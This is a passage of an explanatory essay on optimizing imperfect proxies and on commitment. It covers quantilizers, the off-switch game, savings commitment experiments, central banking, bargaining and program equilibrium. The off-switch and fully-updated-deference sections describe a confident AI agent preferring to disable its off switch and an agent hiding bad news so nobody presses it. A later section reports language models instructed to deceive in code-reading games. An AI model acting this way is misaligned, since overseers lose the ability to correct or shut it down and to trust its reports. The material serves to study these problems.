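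The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. People's preferences are not like that, so a second theorem groups outcomes into categories whose members all have the same reward, and *p* becomes the attainability of a whole category. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, which would make a category no easier to reach than one of its members.

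Their argument seems weaker for broad categories. Suppose everyone agrees that any outcome in which the grid keeps running safely is good, and a capable agent could bring about some such outcome in half of all environments. Then *p* is at least 0.5, and the minimum in the example above falls to 8 bits or less. But somebody has to define "safely". A loose definition would include bad outcomes that a capable optimizer would look for, but a strict one may be nearly as hard to write as *r*\*. The theorems prove that catastrophe follows from certain conditions, but it is an open question how closely real preferences match them. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens when developers train an AI system and then freeze it, since it may not be maximizing any reward when people use it.

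### Stopping short of the maximum

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weak proxy can be useful to an agent that does not pursue it too hard. Their agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment. It then moves toward policies with higher proxy rewards, but pays a penalty for moving far from where it started. Formally, it picks the probabilities *P* that maximize

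*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − *D*(*P*, *P*₀),

where *P*₀ is the random starting point and *D*(*P*, *P*₀) measures how far *P* has moved from it. The number *λ* represents optimization pressure. Of two policies that start out equally likely, one with an expected proxy reward higher by 1 becomes *e*^*λ* times as likely as the other.

When *λ* is zero, the agent gets the contemporary value. When *λ* is very large, it almost always picks the highest-scoring policy in the starting set, which may be the catastrophic one. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law": for any amount of information, however small, some combination of a proxy and a *λ* above zero beats the contemporary value. The only condition is some chance that the starting policies differ in true value.

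The theorem supports two things that AI developers already do, which are penalizing a language model during training for moving too far from an earlier version of itself and stopping training early. Both limit how much the agent can use what it knows, so they also limit how much good it can do. The theorem does not show how to find the right *λ* or how large the improvement is, and it does not guarantee that a particular designer's proxy will work.

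Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, also stop short of the maximum. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary behavior, such as what a human worker might do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.01, it acts like an ordinary worker on one of their best 1% of days, as measured by the proxy.

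This gives a guarantee that does not depend on how the proxy is wrong. Imagine 10,000 equally likely ordinary actions, one of which is a disaster. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks from the top 100. At worst, the disaster is among them, and its probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. In general, no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, so for any harm that counts as a cost of zero or more,

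expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of ordinary behavior.

A maximizer has no such bound, because it will always choose the disaster if the disaster has the highest score. The table below continues the example, with the scores of ordinary actions following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Fraction *q* | Average proxy score | Highest possible chance of disaster |
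|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behavior) | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10% |

Moving from *q* = 0.1 to *q* = 0.001 nearly doubles the score but multiplies the worst-case risk by 100. As *q* falls, each additional point of score adds more risk than the last, which is a reason to stop early if disasters are bad enough.

The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary behavior is, and it covers only a single choice. If a disaster takes three steps and the agent quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.1, all three together can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but then the agent needs a distribution of ordinary plans. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find a cure that no human would have thought of, because ordinary behavior hardly ever includes it.

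### When does the agent itself have a reason to stop?

The limits described so far serve the designer, and an agent that cares only about the proxy has no reason of its own to want them. If its objective is the test score, it loses nothing when children learn less, and telling it about Goodhart's law wouldn't give it a reason to hold back. It would want to correct for the optimizer's curse, but only to get higher scores. A quantilizer that came to value the proxy for its own sake would prefer a smaller *q*, which means stronger optimization.

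The problem changes if the agent aims for whatever the designer wants and treats the proxy as evidence about it. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting an agent keep learning about people's preferences while it works, such as by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Such an agent may also have a reason to let a person stop it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied this reason in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

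0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the human always knows whether the act is good, she will allow it when it is worth +10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −10. Deferring to her is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 by deferring, which equals the expected loss the human prevents. Deferring has the highest expected value, so the robot needs no rule about obedience or desire to be switched off.

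Humans make mistakes, however. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*,

which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot's probability that the act is good is *p*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring beats acting when

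*e* < 1 − *p*.

The robot should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is when it acts alone. Once the robot is 99% sure, the human's error rate has to be below 1%. Even deferring to a perfect human then gains the robot only 0.1, since deferring yields 9.9 and acting alone yields 9.8.

The threshold is this strict because the possible gain and loss are equal. If the bad case were worth −1,000 instead of −10, a robot that was 99% sure would expect to lose 0.1 by acting. Deferring would be worth 9.9 − 19.9*e*, which is better than either acting or switching itself off as long as the human is wrong less than about half the time. So even a confident agent can have a strong reason to defer if it recognizes that an act might be disastrous.

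### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection to this approach is known as the problem of fully updated deference. The robot in the off-switch game defers because it can learn something from the human's decision. An agent that keeps learning about people will eventually learn nearly everything it could from their decisions. Some uncertainty may remain, but if the human cannot reduce it, the agent does best by its own standards to act on its updated estimate and ignore the switch.

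Suppose a human who is wrong 10% of the time reaches for the robot's off switch. By Bayes' rule, a robot that began 60% sure that the act was good is now only 14% sure. It expects to lose about 7 by going ahead, so it lets her switch it off. A robot that began 99% sure is still 92% sure and expects to gain about 8, so it would rather disable the switch. Both robots treat the human's decision as evidence, but the confident one already has stronger evidence that the act is good.

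If the robot's 99% is accurate, the confident robot would be right to go ahead. Out of 1,000 such cases, the human would reach for the switch in 108, and in 99 of those the act would have been good, so she is better off when the robot goes ahead. But if acts like this one are good only 60% of the time, she is usually right to reach for the switch, and a robot that has misjudged its own reliability will stop her from using it.

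The robot's confidence depends on its starting beliefs, as does the correction for the optimizer's curse. If those beliefs rule out what people actually want, no amount of evidence can teach the robot what that is. It may instead become more certain of whichever wrong theory best fits the evidence. Designers can try to give it a wide range of starting theories, but they cannot easily check that the right one is among them. The switch is most useful when the right theory is missing, because it lets people correct a mistake that the robot cannot notice.

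Another reply is that a real agent would never finish learning. People's preferences are complicated and change over time, and new technology creates choices that nobody has considered. If Marklund and colleagues are even roughly right about how much information a safe objective needs, an agent should stay unsure about many outcomes for a long time.

But uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer only if the human knows something the agent doesn't and can judge the act in question. If a plan is so complicated that the human can judge it no better than chance, *e* is 0.5, and the robot that was 60% sure gets 6 − 5 = 1 by deferring and 2 by acting. The robot may also be able to learn what people want without leaving them any control, such as by studying records of their past choices or predicting what they would say.

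Designers could instead make the agent respect the switch whatever it believes about the act. That would avoid the problem of fully updated deference, but the agent's restraint would then come from an added goal or rule rather than from its uncertainty. That goal or rule could also have loopholes. An agent rewarded for never resisting the switch could make sure that nobody ever wants to press it, and hiding bad news might be the easiest way to do that.

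## When does it pay to limit one's own later choices?

The robot in the off-switch game lets somebody else overrule it. An agent may also want to limit its own later choices by making a commitment, a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. A commitment can benefit an agent that faces time inconsistency, which means that when the time comes to act, the agent will prefer a different plan from the one it thinks best now. Time inconsistency can arise because the agent's preferences change, or because other people act on what they expect the agent to do.

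### Ulysses and changing preferences

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Elster regards Ulysses as imperfectly rational, since a perfectly rational man could listen and sail on without being tied up, but Ulysses at least knows that he could not.

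Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that preferences can reverse just because time passes. Suppose a woman values any reward she has to wait for at half its worth, however long the wait. She can have 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after.

| | 10 tomorrow | 15 the day after |
|---|---|---|
| **Value to her today** | 5 | 7.5 |
| **Value to her tomorrow** | 10 | 7.5 |

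Today she values the 15 at 7.5 and the 10 at 5, so she prefers to wait for the 15. Tomorrow the 10 will be available at once, so she will no longer halve its value and will take it instead. By today's valuation, she would lose 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 by switching, so she would give up as much as 2.5 now to prevent it.

Strotz proved that an agent is sure to avoid such reversals only if it discounts at a constant rate. If each day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by *k*, the agent compares 10*k* with 15*k*² today and 10 with 15*k* tomorrow. The second comparison is the first divided by *k*, so the same option wins on both days. This holds even for a very impatient agent. One that halves a reward's value for every day of waiting prefers the 10 both today (5 against 3.75) and tomorrow (10 against 7.5).

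A naive agent does not foresee the reversal, and a sophisticated one does. Suppose the woman is also offered something worth 6 to her today if she gives up both later rewards. If she is naive, she turns it down because she expects to wait for the 15. She then takes the 10 tomorrow, which is worth only 5 to her today. If she is sophisticated but has no means of committing herself, she accepts the 6. Strotz called this "consistent planning", which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. If she can lock in the 15, she should do so for any price below 1.5, the difference between 7.5 and 6. (Whether she could simply resolve to wait, with no lock, is a separate question.)

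Strotz limited his own later choices by having his salary paid over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner.

### What a commitment costs

Such reversals seemed so common that Strotz wondered why people do not commit themselves more often. His answer was that people are uncertain about what they will want or need, so they are also willing to give something up to keep their options open.

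Suppose there is some chance that an emergency will make money three times as valuable to the woman tomorrow, but not the day after. In an emergency, the 10 is worth 30 to her tomorrow, which she values at 15 today. She values the later reward at only 7.5 today, so being locked into it loses her 7.5. Without an emergency, the lock gains her 2.5. Even a free lock is therefore worth having only if the chance of an emergency is below 1 in 4.

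A fee for taking the 10 can be better than a lock. Tomorrow the 10 will look better than the 15 by 2.5, so on an ordinary day a fee of 3 is enough to make her wait and avoid the fee. In an emergency she pays the fee and takes the 10, which costs her 4.5 by today's standard, compared with 7.5 under a lock. The fee is worth having as long as the chance of an emergency is below about 36%.

The fee also has to be high enough. Suppose she underestimates how impatient she will be tomorrow, and expects to count delayed rewards at 0.6 of their value when she will actually count them at 0.5. She then expects to value the 15 at 9, and concludes that a fee of 1.5 will stop her from taking the 10, since that would leave her with 8.5. But tomorrow she values the 15 at only 7.5, so she takes the 10, pays the fee, and ends up worse off than if she had made no commitment.

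### Do commitments help people save?

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), worked with a bank in the Philippines to test a locked savings account. Customers could not withdraw their money until a date they had chosen or until they had saved an amount they had chosen, except in emergencies such as a hospital stay. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so an agent with stable preferences would have little reason to want it. Of the 710 customers offered the account, 202 opened one. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open one, as the theory predicts, but the researchers found no clear effect among men.

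After a year, average savings in the group assigned to the offer, including people who had turned it down, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the control group. This extra increase was about 81% of what customers had started with, though the estimate was imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. Half the accounts received no deposit after the first, and only 6 of the 62 customers who had chosen a target amount reached it. Still, the customers who stuck with the account seem to have liked it. By the one-year mark, 110 accounts had reached their chosen dates, and the owners of 109 left the money in.

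John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied a stricter account, also in the Philippines. She randomly selected half of 913 people on low incomes and offered them an account that required regular deposits. Customers chose their own penalty for missing a deposit. About 27% accepted. Average bank savings rose by 429 pesos relative to the control group, about three times the effect of a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested. Yet 55% of those who accepted defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage.

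John doubts that bad luck explains most of the defaults, because more than half happened immediately after the account was opened, and most customers either stopped at once or completed the whole plan. She thinks many of those who defaulted had chosen penalties too small to change their behavior, like the woman with the fee of 1.5. Customers who seemed more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to open an account, and those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. People who partly understand their inconsistency may therefore end up worse off than fully naive people, who see no reason to sign up.

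People may also refuse a commitment that would help them. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 4,500 pawnshop customers in Mexico City. Under the usual contract, borrowers could repay whenever they liked within three months, and 44% defaulted and lost their pawned valuables. Requiring three monthly installments, with a small fee for late payment, reduced defaults by 17.5% and borrowing costs by 19%. But when borrowers could choose between the contracts, only 11% chose installments.

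The researchers estimated the effect of installments on people who would have declined them by comparing borrowers who had to pay in installments with those who had a choice. Requiring installments saved these people at least as much as it saved the average borrower. One likely reason for declining is overconfidence, since borrowers on average put their chance of getting their valuables back at 92%. The experiment doesn't establish this, and a survey measure of overconfidence did not predict who chose installments.

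*Leveraging behavioral insights to increase savings in low- and middle-income countries*, a 2021 review by the research network J-PAL, draws on 12 randomized evaluations of 21 savings commitment products. Demand was substantial and many of the products raised savings in formal accounts, but people who opened accounts did not always use them. The review raises the possibility that some products work by drawing attention to saving, in which case reminders might have the same effect without restricting anyone.

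Stricter commitments do not always work better. Karlan and Linden (2025), in *Loose knots*, compared two school savings programs in an experiment with 136 Ugandan primary schools. Both held pupils' money until the end of term, but one returned it in cash and the other in vouchers for school supplies and services. Pupils saved more in the cash program. When the researchers also held meetings for parents, the cash program raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations, while the voucher program had no such effect. Some of the money may have been the parents', so the result may partly reflect conflicts within families rather than within one person.

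The highest success rate comes from a study of Indian workers who could set a daily output target and accept half pay per unit if they missed it. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* reports that they met their targets 97% of the time. They seem to have set modest targets to keep themselves from going home early, which is easier than building a new habit. Overall, the evidence shows that commitments can change behavior, but it gives little reason to think that people reliably choose the right ones for themselves.

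### Other people's expectations

Time inconsistency can also arise when preferences do not change. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a rule, even if it has a fixed objective that everyone shares and knows exactly what its policies will do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this holds even if all households are identical and have the same tastes.

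One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. Once houses are there, though, its best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. If the government could bind itself never to protect the area, rational people would stay away. Patents pose a similar problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, society gains by letting anyone copy it. A government that always did what was best at the time would cancel the patent, and inventors would stop relying on its promises.

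Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. They used a general objective, but a simple formula is enough to show the problem. Let *π* be inflation and *π*ᵉ the inflation people expected when they set wages and prices. Inflation is harmful, but a surprise increase temporarily raises employment. If *b* is the value of each unit of surprise inflation, society's loss is

½*π*² − *b*(*π* − *π*ᵉ).

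By the time the central bank acts, expected inflation, *π*ᵉ, is fixed. Raising inflation slightly then increases the loss at rate *π* and reduces it at rate *b*, so the bank chooses *π* = *b*, whatever people expected. People can work this out beforehand, so they expect inflation of *b*. Nobody is surprised, employment does not rise, and the loss is *b*²/2. If a binding rule sets inflation at zero, people expect zero and the loss is zero.

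The table gives society's loss when *b* is 2. Lower numbers are better.

| | Bank chooses 0 | Bank chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **People expect 0** | 0 | −2 |
| **People expect 2** | 4 | 2 |

Inflation of 2 gives the lower loss in both rows, so a bank that is free to choose will always pick it. People therefore expect 2, and the loss is 2. Taking that option away helps the bank only because people then expect 0, which moves the bank from the bottom row to the top.

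The bank is not being shortsighted, since each decision can take the whole future into account, as Kydland and Prescott stress. But people formed their expectations about today's policy in the past, so today's policymaker has no reason to consider how the policy affected those expectations. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can tell when a policymaker breaks one, and suggested that changes to the rules might take effect only after two years. By then people would have adjusted their expectations, so a change could not surprise them. The background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004) also applies the argument to tax rates.

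### The conservative central banker

A fixed rule prevents the bank from responding to events. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, analysed the alternative of appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. This banker wants low inflation, so no rule is needed to make him choose it. But when a large shock hits the economy, such as a jump in oil prices, he does too little to stabilize employment. Rogoff showed that the ideal banker therefore gives inflation a large but finite extra weight.

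A small extension of the formula gives the same pattern. Let the value of surprise inflation be *b* + *s*, where *s* is a shock that averages zero and has a standard deviation of *σ*. The bank learns *s* only after people have formed their expectations. A banker who multiplies the cost of inflation by *w* chooses inflation of (*b* + *s*)/*w*, and society's expected loss is

(*b*² + *σ*²)/(2*w*²) − *σ*²/*w*.

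This is lowest when *w* = 1 + *b*²/*σ*². If *b* is 2 and *σ* is 1, the best banker cares five times as much about inflation as society does.

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Banker who shares society's objective | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fixed rule of zero inflation | 0 | 0 |
| Banker with *w* = 5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Banker told to aim for −2 | 0 | −0.5 |

The last row illustrates Svensson's proposal in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (1995). The banker gives inflation the same weight as society does, but his target is below the rate society wants by exactly the amount he will be tempted to overshoot. Average inflation therefore equals the rate society wants, and he still responds fully to shocks. This result holds only if the effects of shocks on output and unemployment do not persist.

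Larger shocks strengthen the case for discretion. In this model, a banker who shares society's objective does as well as the fixed rule when *σ* equals *b*, and better when *σ* is larger. Delegation also solves only part of the original problem, because a government that can dismiss the banker or change his target at any time has not really committed itself.

### What remains if preferences are stable

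An agent whose ranking of two future options stays the same as they draw nearer has no reason to bind itself as Ulysses did. A locked savings account would only reduce its flexibility. But the agent would still face the problem that Kydland and Prescott described, because the government in their model already has stable preferences.

Greater intelligence would not solve this problem either. The central bank in the example makes no mistakes, and it does badly because people can predict what it will do. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people have some idea of how policy will respond to events. If nobody's behavior depended on predictions about the agent, the problem would disappear, so a lone castaway with stable preferences would gain nothing from this kind of commitment.

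A commitment of this kind therefore helps an agent with stable preferences only if it changes what other people expect, which is also the purpose of threats and promises. If the central bank secretly bound itself to zero inflation while people still expected inflation of 2, society's loss would be 4, the worst result in the table.

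## When does it pay to let others see that one is committed?

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up an option. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe he will stop there, since he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. Once he shows the seller the bet, she knows she can't sell to him for more than $16,000.

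The bet helps the buyer only because it changes what the seller does. Schelling thought union leaders use the same tactic when they persuade their members, before wage talks, that the company can easily pay $2 an hour. The leaders might then lose their positions if they accepted $1.60, and the company knows it.

### Paying a manager to sell too much

A bargainer can also commit by handing the decision to someone with different incentives. Schelling's example was a car insurance company, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. John Vickers (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987), similarly showed that when firms compete, an owner who cares only about profit may earn more by hiring a manager who cares about something else.

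Suppose two firms make the same product, and each decides how much to make. The more they make in total, the lower the price. Let the margin, meaning the price minus the cost of making one unit, be 12 minus total output. If the firms make *x* and *y* units, the first firm's profit is

*x*(12 − *x* − *y*).

The firm's profit is highest when its output is *x* = (12 − *y*)/2, where *y* is its rival's output. The rival's best output is likewise (12 − *x*)/2. Both firms are therefore producing their best output when each makes 4 units, which leaves a margin of 4 per unit and earns each firm 16. This is an equilibrium because neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output.

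Now suppose the first owner publicly tells her manager to count a bonus of 3 for every unit sold. The manager maximizes *x*(15 − *x* − *y*) and so makes (15 − *y*)/2 units. The rival's rule has not changed, but it now expects the first firm to make more, so it makes less. In the new equilibrium the first firm makes 6 units and the rival makes 3. The margin is 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. (The profit figures leave out the bonus itself, because the owner can cut the manager's fixed salary by the same amount.)

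The owner gains only if the rival can see the instruction. If the rival cannot see it and keeps making 4 units, making 6 leaves a margin of 2 and a profit of 12, which is less than she would have earned without the bonus.

The rival also has to believe that the instruction will last. When the rival makes 3 units, the first firm's most profitable output is 4.5 units, which would earn it 20.25. The owner would therefore like to announce the bonus, wait for the rival to cut back, and then secretly cancel the bonus. A rival that suspects this will not cut back to 3. Schelling pointed out a similar weakness in the house buyer's bet. The seller can offer the person who took the bet a small sum to call it off, threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise. That person would get nothing from a sale at $16,000, so he would gain by accepting. The buyer can guard against this by betting with someone the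 seller can't easily reach, or with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much.

Finally, the rival must still be able to change its output. If it has already signed contracts to deliver 4 units, the first owner still earns only 12 by making 6, even if the rival sees and believes the instruction.

Which commitment helps depends on how the other side responds. In this example, a firm produces less when it expects its rival to produce more, so looking aggressive is profitable. If firms instead set prices for similar products, a firm usually answers a price cut with one of its own. Fershtman and Judd found that an owner then earns more by discouraging her manager from chasing sales, because higher prices at her firm lead the rival to charge more too.

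The other owner can use the same tactic. If the first firm's bonus is *b* and its rival's is *c*, the first firm makes (12 + 2*b* − *c*)/3 units at a margin of (12 − *b* − *c*)/3. Its profit, the product of the two, is highest when *b* = (12 − *c*)/4. If the rival pays no bonus, the best bonus is 3, as above. When each bonus is the best reply to the other, both are 2.4. The table compares this bonus with none, and the first owner's profit comes first in each cell.

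| | Rival gives no bonus | Rival gives a bonus of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **No bonus** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Bonus of 2.4** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by committing, whatever the other does, but when both commit, each earns 11.52 instead of 16. Customers benefit because the firms sell 9.6 units in total instead of 8, at a lower price.

### When do cooperators do better than cheats?

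The bonus helps one owner by hurting the other, but a visible commitment can also help both sides, as it does with Parfit's driver in the desert. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on cases like this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain more by cheating, while a "straightforward maximizer" cheats whenever she would gain from it.

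As McClennen (1988) explains in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, constrained maximizers benefit from better opportunities, because other people let them into arrangements that would be closed to a known cheat. They do not get more out of each situation than cheats do.

This advantage depends on how well people recognize each other. Take the payoffs from the earlier table, in which a person gets 3 for cheating a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if neither does, and 0 for being cheated. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one meets a cheat, she mistakes him for a cooperator and gets cheated with probability *q*. In all other meetings nobody cooperates and each person gets 1.

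A constrained maximizer expects 1 + *p* from meeting another constrained maximizer and 1 − *q* from meeting a cheat. Overall she expects

*r*(1 + *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A cheat gets 1 from meeting another cheat. From meeting a constrained maximizer he expects 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Overall he expects 1 + 2*rq*. The constrained maximizer does better when

*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*,

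which simplifies to

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, they do better than cheats only when *p*, the chance that they recognize each other, is more than three times *q*, the chance that a cheat fools them. Suppose they recognize each other 90% of the time. If cheats fool them 20% of the time, constrained maximizers average 1.35 and cheats average 1.2. At 30%, both average 1.3. At 40%, constrained maximizers average 1.25 and cheats average 1.4.

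The fewer constrained maximizers there are, the harder the condition is to meet. When they are 10% of the population, *p* has to be more than 11 times *q*, and when they are 1%, more than 101 times. Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, *p* has to be more than twice *q*. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, constrained maximizers do better only if they make up more than about 29% of the population. If people tend to copy whoever is doing better, a society that starts above this share will move toward cooperation, and one that starts below it will move toward cheating.

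That prediction assumes *p* and *q* are fixed, which seems optimistic. Cheats gain from looking honest, so they have a reason to push *q* up, while constrained maximizers have a reason to get better at spotting cheats. Gauthier's condition therefore gives nobody a reason to be trustworthy where trustworthiness is easy to fake.

The calculation also assumes that a constrained maximizer will actually cooperate, though she could get 3 by cheating. Whether cooperating is rational is a separate question. Crossley (1996) argues in *Toxic dispositions in strategic rational choice* that it is if the act belongs to a plan that is best overall. In some situations the question doesn't arise. McClennen imagines a prisoner's dilemma in which both players announce their choices to a referee and can keep revising them until neither wants to change. If one player switches to cheating, the other will see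 it and switch too. Even a straightforward maximizer would therefore cooperate under these rules, without needing to be constrained.

### Agents that can read each other's code

People have to guess at each other's dispositions from faces and reputations, but computer programs could read each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz considers players who submit programs to choose their actions for them, and each program can read the others before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

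A player who submits such a program cannot cheat later, because the program carries out the choice. Cooperation is therefore stable even if the players play the game only once. However, two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Tennenholtz proved a much more general result. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold him to, however well he responds. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, since a player can always get at least that much by defecting. If the players can produce an outcome by choosing their actions independently, and it gives each of them at least his threat point, then some program equilibrium produces it. Each program carries out its part of the outcome if all the programs match, and punishes anyone whose program differs.

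The two firms could use this method too. Each could submit a program that makes 3 units if the other program is identical and 4 units otherwise. Both would earn 18, and a firm that submitted anything else would earn at most 16. But total output would fall from 8 units to 6, so customers would pay higher prices.

Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile. Two programs that work in the same way will defect against each other if one of them contains an extra space. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects, so it doesn't need an exact match.

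Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each is waiting for a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for writing proofs. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate." If there were a proof of it, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof and cooperates.

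FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written in different programming languages. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. Against PrudentBot, a visible commitment to cooperate helps only if it is conditional.

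A program's default action when it finds no proof also matters. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) compared a version of FairBot with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. They proved that the more trusting program always gets cheated. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, so they must choose opposite actions. No program can cheat the FairBot version, so it must be the one that defects.

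Proofs may be impractical when the other program is hard to analyse, as a large neural network is. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that simulates its opponent instead. With a small probability *ε* it cooperates at once. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would act against it and copies that action. Two such programs can simulate each other and still finish, because each level of simulation has some chance of being the last. At the last level one of them cooperates, and every level above copies it. With *ε* at 0.05, the chain averages 19 simulations. An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.1, so it would do better to cooperate and get 2.

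This does not extend easily to three or more players. If each simulated program has to simulate two others, the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level and the process may never finish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved the problem by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine when they all stop. Programs built this way can reach any achievable outcome that gives each player strictly more than his threat point. Cooper and colleagues also proved that simulation without shared random numbers cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's exact matching can.

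Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used language models to test some of these ideas in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They asked models to predict from code alone whether each of 239 strategies would keep cooperating for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. They also had a model write programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to cooperate, to deceive, or only to maximize its score. Between matches, the model could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own.

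They then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. Either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the initial mix. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the score-maximizers always won. Readable code therefore did not reliably favor cooperators, even though the model could read it well. The agents' programs also inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and later relied more on how the opponent had behaved.

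### How much do others have to see?

Agents will seldom see each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Then, if players don't choose their programs at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game without code-reading. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

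An agent can reveal a great deal about itself without gaining any trust if nothing it reveals limits what it will do. Suppose players can test each other's programs only on a known set of inputs. A program could cooperate on those inputs and defect on all others, so passing the test would prove nothing about how it will play the real game.

For cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight programs. Each program received some information about which opponent it faced, and they measured transparency as the share of the program's uncertainty that this information removed. Each program also had a caution level, which was how sure it had to be that its partner was suitable before it would cooperate. When programs had to be 80% sure, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population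 reached it. When programs had to be only 50% sure, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, and when they had to be certain, only full transparency was enough.

A small gain in visibility may therefore have no effect or tip a whole population into cooperation. The exact thresholds probably mean little beyond these eight programs. Even the sharp jump depends on the assumed answer to an unsolved mathematical question about how a few pairs of programs would play. If that answer is wrong, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold.

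### Threats and races to commit

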